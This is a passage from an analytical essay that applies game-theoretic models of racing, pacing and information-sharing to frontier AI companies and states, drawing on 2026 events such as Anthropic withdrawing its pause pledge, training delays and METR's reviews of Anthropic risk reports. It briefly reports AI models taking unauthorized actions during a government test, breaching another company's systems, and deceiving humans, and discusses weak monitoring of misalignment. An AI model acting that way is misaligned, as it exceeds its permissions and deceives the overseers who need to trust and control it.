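The same slowdown is worth 0.370 if the rival also slows down after catching up. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to do so, which is much less trust than most of the stag hunts in the previous section required. But with a lead of more than about 0.29, the leader would not slow down at once even if it were certain that its rival would join in, because the lead is worth more than the safety. Roussel and colleagues found the opposite, that a big lead makes caution easier. Their frontrunner can pause and still expect to win a single prize, whereas the leader here loses some of its income each day that its rival gains on it.

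Once both firms are pacing at 0.9, the grim trigger from the RAND model can keep them there by threatening permanent racing after any breach. A firm that starts racing gains no lead, because its rival sees the breach and responds at once. The value of the first firm's future falls from 0.400 to 0.345. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard can never rise above the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. Unlike the RAND model, this one has no finishing line, so the threat never weakens.

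At a hazard of 1.2, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Each moment on the safety line spares it that hazard while it gives up only 1.0 in growth, so it gets 0.322 instead of 0.313. Permanent racing therefore would not last, even without a promise, because whichever firm is ahead will want to slow down.

### How much danger the firms would accept

These cutoffs compare the danger with the growth of profits, so companies might race even when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose that racing together would make two companies' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing together. Pacing can then hold only if the effective hazard is at least 0.2 a year, which at a constant rate means about an 18% chance of disaster within the first year. At half that risk the companies would race, and judged by their own profits, they would be right to. Fudenberg and Koh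 count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily. People outside the companies would presumably want a slowdown at a risk far below 18% a year.

Pacing also has to start before safety falls too far behind. Existing models above the safety line remain dangerous during a pause, so two firms that stop to let safety catch up give up growth and still face risk until it does. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they would wait only if safety needed no more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace if they had started in time. It is hard to say whether AI companies have already passed that point, because nobody has a scale that measures capabilities and safety in the same units.

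Faster safety work helps mainly by letting the firms grow faster while pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.3 would then allow permanent pacing, which it previously ruled out.

Self-interested cooperation does not always produce the safest outcome. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which the firms take turns running ahead of the safety line and both earn more than they would from steady pacing.

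### What the chief executives said in January 2026

An analyst placing a real race in one of these regions would want to know whether the companies prefer going slowly together to going fast together. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that two chief executives expressed something close to this preference at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered "I think so." Both added that they could not do it alone. Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Amodei's reason, in a Davos exchange quoted by The AI Daily Brief, was that geopolitical adversaries were building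 the same technology at a similar pace.

Transformer concluded that the executives faced a prisoner's dilemma. Their answers are evidence against a deadlock, but they fit a stag hunt just as well, because in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask Hassabis whether Google DeepMind would stay paused if everyone else had paused and it could safely race ahead.

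The answers were also about different things, since Hassabis was willing to consider a complete pause, whereas Amodei spoke of going more slowly. By November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. If everybody paused, only the first reason would disappear. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The answer matters because if it is no, there is no deal on a full stop to enforce, although there may still be one on a slower pace.

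Companies can also make statements like these without sacrificing anything, so their written policies and what they have given up are better evidence.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions, regardless of what its rivals did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, in which Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures.

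Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives as the main reason a "collective action problem", in which one developer pausing while others pressed on without strong safeguards would let the least careful developers set the pace and leave the responsible ones unable to do safety research. Anthropic now keeps separate lists of what it will do whatever happens and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry list alone. An Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

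In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to prove that the risk was high. By the time a slow laboratory study finished, there were stronger models. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards that the highest levels seemed to require might also be beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

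The argument about rivals fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model quite well. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm that slows down while its rival races loses money, and once the rival has overtaken it, its restraint no longer makes anyone safer. A rational company would not keep an unconditional promise in that position, and a rational rival would not expect it to. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so no careless rival had forced it to withdraw the promise. It had a commitment problem, and withdrew the promise because it could foresee a time when it wouldn't want to keep it.

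Anthropic could do this because nobody outside the company had a veto. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July.

Critics took the change as proof that the original promise had never been firm. One of them, thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He added that breaking a promise openly was still better than breaking it quietly later. The damage to trust may outlast the policy, since rivals will remember this broken promise when deciding whether to believe Anthropic's next one.

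The old policy did some good. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy. One company can evidently get others to follow when following requires fairly little sacrifice. The demanding part of the promise, a long pause while rivals caught up, was never tested.

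### Promises that depend on rivals

What replaced the pledge is a set of commitments that apply only if competitors are in a certain position. They concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's current wording, there are two situations in which it promises to delay:

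- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

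It also promises to try to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more costly, though not necessarily to delay for it.

Together, the two promises to delay resemble the strategy that sustains pacing in the model, in which the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then proceed carefully. But on its own, the promise about having a lead describes the plan that earned 0.3396, which is to slow down until a rival catches up and then race. A company interested only in profit would keep that promise if the danger were above the upper cutoff, or if it thought its rivals would probably be careful once they caught up.

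Neither promise covers the case in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which may well be the usual case in this industry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to. But rivals cannot plan around a pause that Anthropic has not committed to. The company also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

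OpenAI had allowed for weaker safeguards more directly. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

There is a respectable case for clauses that make a company's restraint depend on its rivals' restraint. This condition is what keeps pacing stable at 0.9. If a company promised to be careful regardless, its rivals would lose nothing by being careless. But the threat works only if it hurts the firm that misbehaves. A careless newcomer that was never going to cooperate loses little when the others relax their standards, though the public loses a good deal. With many companies, such a clause can let the least careful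 one lower the standard for all of them.

### What the companies have done

Companies have slowed down unilaterally in 2026 without having promised to. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

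Anthropic went further on November 30, when it announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and tighter security around the model's weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

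If a typical lead is three months, a six-week delay gives up half of it, so the delay is a more credible signal than anything said at Davos. The signal is still limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and will make up for some of the lost time. A delay that a company chooses at a convenient time also reveals little about what it would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

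In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the leader has slowed down a little, and how much that helps depends on what the others do as they catch up. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own call for guardrails within hours. A matching delay would have been much stronger evidence that the industry can control its own pace.

### More firms, open weights and impatient investors

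A real race differs from the model in several ways that affect whether pacing would last, most obviously in having more than two companies. The leader in the example needed only a 17% chance that its one rival would pace after catching up. If it had five rivals who decided independently, and a single defector was enough to restart the race, it would need about a 70% chance that each would pace. Punishment also becomes harder to target, because renewed racing hurts the firms that kept their word as well as the defector. An open agreement might make everyone's intentions clearer, but it carries legal risks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

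Open-weight developers, who publish their AI models for anyone to download and run, are even harder to fit into the theoretical model, in which a firm can stop at any time and wait for safety to catch up. Nobody can recall a published AI model, and its users can keep modifying it whatever its developer decides. Open-weight developers that don't depend on selling access to the most advanced systems may also have little to lose if pacing breaks down.

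If even one company outside the agreement refuses to slow down, the others can hold back only until it catches up. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the American companies went at half speed and a Chinese company kept going at full speed, it would catch up in one to two years. That is a worthwhile amount of time for safety research, and catching up would take longer if the Chinese company relies on copying the leaders, but the slowdown could not last indefinitely.

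Investors influence how much a company cares about the distant future. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the distance between the frontier and safety, as in the example where the effective hazard is 0.9. If the discount rate rises from 3 to 7, the effective hazard drops to about 0.47, because the worst dangers of a race come late and an impatient firm gives them little weight. This is below the lower cutoff, so pacing would collapse even though the technology is no safer.

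Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, according to WPXI. Investors therefore do not always react badly to a slowdown. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company and a delay of six weeks. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay in which a competitor took Anthropic's customers.

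### When safety depends on spending

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed, but companies pay for much of the research themselves. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its AI models. Such moves slow frontier development and speed up safety research. The model also leaves out companies' temptation to rely on each other's research. If one company's safety research protects everybody, each would like the others to pay for it, and too little gets done even when all of them are pacing.

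Amodei argues that competition can instead make companies more responsible. In what he calls a race to the top, other companies adopt published safety methods. Recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices also tell the employers they turned down, who then become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that the strategy draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, which is a poor trade if the responsible practices are still far from adequate.

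This disagreement also matters for Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. If useful safety research requires access to the most advanced models, a careful company that falls behind slows that research, and pausing alone is worse than it looks in the model. If researchers can do most of the research on slightly older models, a pause slows it very little. Anthropic asserted that responsible developers would lose their ability to do this research, but how much they would lose depends on how far behind they fell.

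The top speed can also rise. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Doubling the top speed in the example while safety stays at 0.5 raises the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 3.0. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the gap, the effective hazard rises to about 2.1, and pacing remains one of two equilibria. Faster progress therefore makes restraint harder to sustain unless people expect the danger to grow with it or safety work also speeds up.

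Perhaps the model's most important omission is the possibility of a permanent win. A firm that gets ahead earns more for a while, but its rival can always respond. If a lead in AI could become permanent, as the argument for racing to superintelligence assumes, renewed racing might come too late to punish the firm that broke its promise. The threat to resume racing also depends on each firm seeing a breach as soon as it happens, so pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress.

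## Testing what rivals can know about each other

A company that holds back may not know how capable or how safe a rival's AI is. It also may not know whether the rival wants to slow down, or whether the rival would respond if someone else slowed down first.

A company that learns about a rival's capabilities, intentions or safety may still not know about the other two. It could know exactly how well the rival's best model performs and still have no idea whether the rival would stop training if the company did. A rival might sincerely want a slower race but keep going because it can't tell whether anyone else has slowed down. Even the rival may not know how safe its own models are.

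Rivals can't learn much by asking each other when they have reason to mislead, as Fearon's bargaining model showed. They need evidence, but some kinds of information make a race more dangerous, while others make restraint easier.

### How far a race goes when everyone can see

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) begins with two firms that see everything. Each advances at full speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. Profits and disasters work much as they do in the pacing model that the same economists published two months later, except that here the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

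Full observation limits how far the firms go. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other, level with it, is deciding whether to continue alone. Continuing raises its profit at some percentage rate but exposes all its future profit to the hazard, so it should stop once the hazard is at least as high as that rate. The limit is the first point where this is true. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue, so neither firm goes further in any equilibrium. The argument also works for more than two firms, provided each immediately sees the others stop.

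The ceiling can still be very high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for market share. With one set of their parameters, a firm's progress raises the value of its product at a rate of 0.3 and, when the firms are level, its market share at a rate of 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2, grows at a rate of 0.4, and reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains, after about 3.5 units of time. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 78%.

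If the firms could choose one stopping date for both, neither would count on taking market share from the other. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about 1.0 unit of time, with a 22% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that competing firms never stop before a monopolist would. In this example they stop after about 1.9 units, with a 44% chance of disaster. Complete openness therefore ends the race, but much later than either firm would like.

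This result holds only if stopping ends the danger. If the danger stays at its current level, as it might with models already in use, a firm that stops only prevents the hazard from growing. It then stops only if its rate of gain falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. In the market example this ratio never reaches 0.4, while the gain stays at 0.8, so there is no ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh describe a "nothing left to lose" effect, in which firms already facing severe risk have little future left to protect and so readily accept more risk.

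### When the news arrives late

Observation is never instant, so Fudenberg and Koh next add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival, which is still advancing, and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates.

In one example, the hazard is 1, so racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does.

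With these figures, even very slow news is useful. As long as the average delay is below 15 units, a firm gains by stopping first, even against a rival that will race until it hears the news, and every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop. With an average delay of 15, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster, but the firm should take that chance because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. When the average delay is longer than 15, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one too.

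Even with shorter delays, both firms may hold out beyond the ceiling, because each would rather its rival stopped first. But the firm that holds out longer gains very little when the delay is short, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### How doubt about a rival changes the result

Slow news is tolerable in that example because each firm is certain that its rival will stop on hearing it. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it learns. They call such a firm "crazy", although a firm whose leaders sincerely saw no danger would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability that the rival would stop when stopping is in its interest.

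Suppose that the average delay is 2 units and the other figures stay the same. The outcome depends on trust as follows:

- Below about 8.7%, trust is so low that both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, an agreement to stop on a particular date can hold, but racing until disaster is an equilibrium too, because neither firm is willing to stop first.
- Above 17.4%, stopping first is better than racing forever. The firms may still fail to stop, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50% trust, the chance that two willing firms both race forever is at most about 4%.

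These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle range disappears and the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless trust is above about 38%. As in the stag hunts, firms need more trust when they face less danger.

### How more transparency can end an agreement

Faster news can eventually make up for low trust, but it may first destroy an agreement that was working. This happens because firms can either stop together on an agreed date or have one stop first and the other follow, and faster news affects the two differently.

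The table gives the value of each course for a firm that thinks there is about an 8% chance its rival is willing to stop. The hazard is back at 1. In the second and third columns, a willing rival stops on the agreed date. In the fourth, it stops only when it hears that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Both race forever |
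|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When the delay is 4, a firm that waits for confirmation probably has to race through a long and dangerous period, so it does better by keeping the agreement. When the delay is 1, the wait is short enough to be worth the risk. Each firm would keep racing until it saw the other stop, so neither would stop on the agreed date. News still travels too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile, so both race to disaster. When the delay is 0.25, a firm gains by stopping first because a willing rival will follow quickly.

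At this level of trust, the agreement fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Between those delays, better monitoring has made an avoidable disaster certain. Even very fast news only partly reverses this. With a delay of 0.25, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that two willing firms have at most about a 56% chance of racing forever.

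The firm that waits for confirmation can take advantage of its rival only because the rival cannot restart, so this doesn't mean companies should withhold information from their rivals. Real companies can usually resume training, and the threat to do so would make waiting less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats could support stopping well below the ceiling, though they could also keep a race going beyond it. The warning applies best to steps that are hard to undo, such as dismantling a computing cluster. For those, both sides would be safer acting in small, matching stages than relying on a modest improvement in monitoring.

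### When companies can hide their best models

In the pacing model, where firms can speed up and slow down freely, hidden progress has a simpler effect. In one version of the model in Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, each firm deploys a model only after a fixed lag. Profits and danger depend on deployed models, and a firm can't see the models its rival hasn't deployed yet. A firm can therefore start racing in secret, and its rival keeps pacing until the first model built at the faster pace is deployed. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the cheater's lead.

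This example keeps the earlier figures, in which safety advances at half the top speed and permanent pacing is worth 0.400, but uses a constant hazard of 0.8. If the lag is 0.2, secretly starting a race is worth 0.386, so the firm keeps its promise. If the lag is 0.5, cheating is worth 0.410 and pacing collapses. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.35.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
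|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | no limit |

Secrecy is thus most harmful where firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. At or above the upper cutoff of 1.0, a firm's promise doesn't depend on seeing what its rival does. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing wouldn't last even with openness.

For a rough idea of the times involved, suppose one unit is two and a half years. Racing would then make profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing, as in the previous section's illustration. With a hazard of 0.8, or about a 27% chance of disaster in the first year, pacing could survive a lag of about ten and a half months. With a hazard of 0.6, or about a 21% chance, it could survive a lag of less than three months. These figures are only a guide, partly because the example assumes very impatient companies, but they show that a few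 months of secrecy could decide whether pacing lasts.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest having an outside evaluator, such as METR, work inside the company. A company that let one in would give up the option of cheating in secret, and in return its rivals would have less reason to fear that it was cheating.

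### When knowing a rival's capability is dangerous

Older models seem to support the opposite policy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report; 2016 journal article), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race could become more dangerous as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities.

Each team in their model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

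Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks, but a weak team can win only against another weak team. The race is safest when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no special reason to gamble.

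Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, as the second row shows. With less enmity, the second-placed team doesn't fight as hard to win, so a leader that can see its position can be careful with a smaller lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more information in races with low enmity, where capability matters little compared with cutting corners, and otherwise keep it to themselves. They add that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

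In that model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably the better performer wins. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. In the paper's simulation of a high-enmity race, making capabilities public increases the danger only if decisiveness is above about 6. In less predictable races, openness reduces the danger on balance, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that are close together gain too little from cutting corners on safety.

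Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev was bluffing about Soviet production, so it rushed to build them. American officials discovered the mistake in 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented that race. It also seems to have discouraged nuclear competition, since many states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have chosen not to compete.

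When the rivals were close, openness did more harm. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme a low priority, sped it up. South Africa had assembled a nuclear weapon by 1979 but kept its programme secret, and its rivals did not rush to match it. These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, because the economists and political scientists who developed it chose them as illustrations and each case has other plausible explanations. South Africa's rivals, for instance, may have lacked the means or the desire to race.

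The AI race has probably become more decisive in this sense since 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a field matures and people learn what a given investment will produce. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since found no clear bottleneck that would halt the acceleration at Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Companies that expect money and computing power to produce such progress have good reason to think that small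 advantages matter.

### A rival's position and a rival's conduct

The two groups of models conflict less than they seem to, because they deal with different kinds of information. In the older models, teams learn how strong their rivals are, but they can't make an agreement or react to what a rival does later. Learning that the race is close can only lead them to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns whether its rival is still racing, and it can respond by slowing down or speeding up. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would have a different effect if states could make agreements and adjust to each other's behaviour.

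A company considering restraint therefore needs to know what its rival is doing more than it needs to know how good the rival's models are. An inspector could confirm, without publishing the test scores of a company's latest model, that the company had not started a forbidden training run, although any inspection that close carries some risk of leaking secrets.

Information about a rival's conduct can also reveal its position, because a company that knows where its rival started and how fast it has moved since can work out where it is now. Pacing also tends to keep companies close together, which Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous when everyone knows they are close. That danger should be smaller while an agreement holds, since neither side is cutting corners to win, but it would return if the agreement broke down. It seems wise to agree on limits, and on how to confirm them, before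 exchanging detailed information about capabilities.

Letting each company decide what to reveal has a further drawback. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a leader should disclose a large lead and conceal a small one. But if leaders followed this advice, their rivals would soon learn to take silence as a sign of a close race. Requiring the same disclosure from everyone would avoid that problem.

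### What outsiders can see in 2026

Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but companies also use unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company under the name Model 2, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic judged Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

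Even a small gap matters because it can hide a change of speed. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. That argument no longer worked once METR included the internal models. A rival that watched only public releases could therefore have missed an acceleration, which it would need to notice if the companies had agreed to pace development.

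Published reports are slow to inform rivals. Anthropic's August report described its models as of mid-July, and its previous risk report came out in February. If Anthropic keeps to that interval, a change that began just after mid-July might not appear in a risk report for about seven months. By the rough conversion above, pacing could still work despite that delay at a hazard of 0.8 but not at 0.6. An outside evaluator can be quicker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a month that ended on March 16, and METR published it on May 19, about two months later.

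Safety is harder to observe than capability, even for an AI's developer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests for eleven months. Anthropic's models had also become too capable for its best task-based tests of whether they could automate research. ITmedia adds that Anthropic warned of abilities that might appear only when models are under unusual pressure. A company in this position could honestly tell its rivals that its AI was safe and be wrong.

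METR has checked some of Anthropic's safety claims. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from very low to low. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised the review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

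The reasons METR gave in October are less reassuring than that summary. Its best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. A rating based on the models' limited capabilities will go out of date as they improve, so a rival could not rely on it for long.

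METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor who read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access between August 12 and October 29, for the study that found the acceleration. In its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence might help other developers. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure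 how to put the evidence together.

This arrangement frustrates anyone who wants to check the conclusions, but it resembles what two companies trying to pace their development would need. An evaluator that both trusted could look at everything, keep the technical details secret and report whether each was keeping to the agreed speed. METR has some experience working inside several competing companies. It would still need regular access and the right to report a breach immediately, without the company's permission. A study that takes eleven weeks and then goes through redaction is too slow to be the only safeguard if pacing works only when breaches are detected quickly.

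Even an evaluator with perfect access could not tell a company how its rival would respond to restraint. Internal plans might help, but the rival's leaders may not know what they would do until they faced the choice, and they could change their minds. The best evidence is how a rival has behaved when someone else slowed down, and there is little of it so far. Companies could get more by starting with short, reversible slowdowns that require some sacrifice but would not be disastrous if the rival didn't join in.

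Governments would face the same uncertainties with more at stake. Evidence that a rival is far ahead might persuade a weaker state that racing is pointless, as in some of the nuclear cases. It might also convince the weaker state that it will soon be unable to defend itself.

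## Testing whether a state losing the race would strike first

A state may have a reason to attack if it expects to fall so far behind in a race that it can no longer defend itself, and believes it can still prevent that. Falling behind does not by itself give it a reason. Powell's account of war as a commitment problem explains why the state's rival may be unable to talk it out of attacking, even when both would prefer peace.

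### When a declining state does better by fighting

Suppose two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in total. The benefits that arrive before the balance of power shifts are worth 1 − δ and the later ones are worth δ, so δ is the weight of the future. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with the lower probability p2. A war at either time would settle the division for good and reduce the declining state's payoff by c.

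Attacking now is worth p1 − c. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer in the meantime is all of the current benefits, worth 1 − δ. After the shift, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, p2 − c. An attack therefore pays when

p1 − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p2 − c).

With p1 = 0.6, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, attacking is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.2 + 0.8(p2 − 0.1), which reaches 0.5 only if p2 is at least 0.475. The declining state will accept a fall from 0.6 to 0.475 but will attack to avoid a larger one.

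Both states would do better with a lasting deal than with that war. If p2 is 0.2, waiting is worth only 0.28 to the declining state, so it attacks and gets 0.5. The rising state gets 0.3 if the war costs both states the same. A permanent split of 0.55 to 0.45 would give each of them more, but after the shift the rising state could get 0.7 by fighting and would no longer accept 0.45. Fearon's bargaining range exists at every moment, but it moves, and nobody can hold the rising state to the old terms. *Against Racing to AGI* likewise describes preventive war as particularly plausible when rivals can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate.

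Making war more costly has a limited effect, because it also weakens the declining state's later threats. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the lowest p2 compatible with peace falls only to 0.425. Attacking stops making sense altogether only when c reaches 0.4, because the current benefits alone are then worth as much as a war.

The speed of the shift matters more. If the state's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.2 in one step, it fights. If the chance instead drops by 0.1 in each of four periods, peace can hold throughout, because the rising state can compensate its rival at every step. When the shift is so soon that the current benefits are worth only 0.05, even a drop from 0.6 to 0.57 makes the state fight.

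These figures assume that the rising state will later take as much from its rival as it can. If the declining state could count on getting p2 later instead of p2 − c, peace would hold in the original example as long as p2 was at least 0.375.

### How decisive the shift would be

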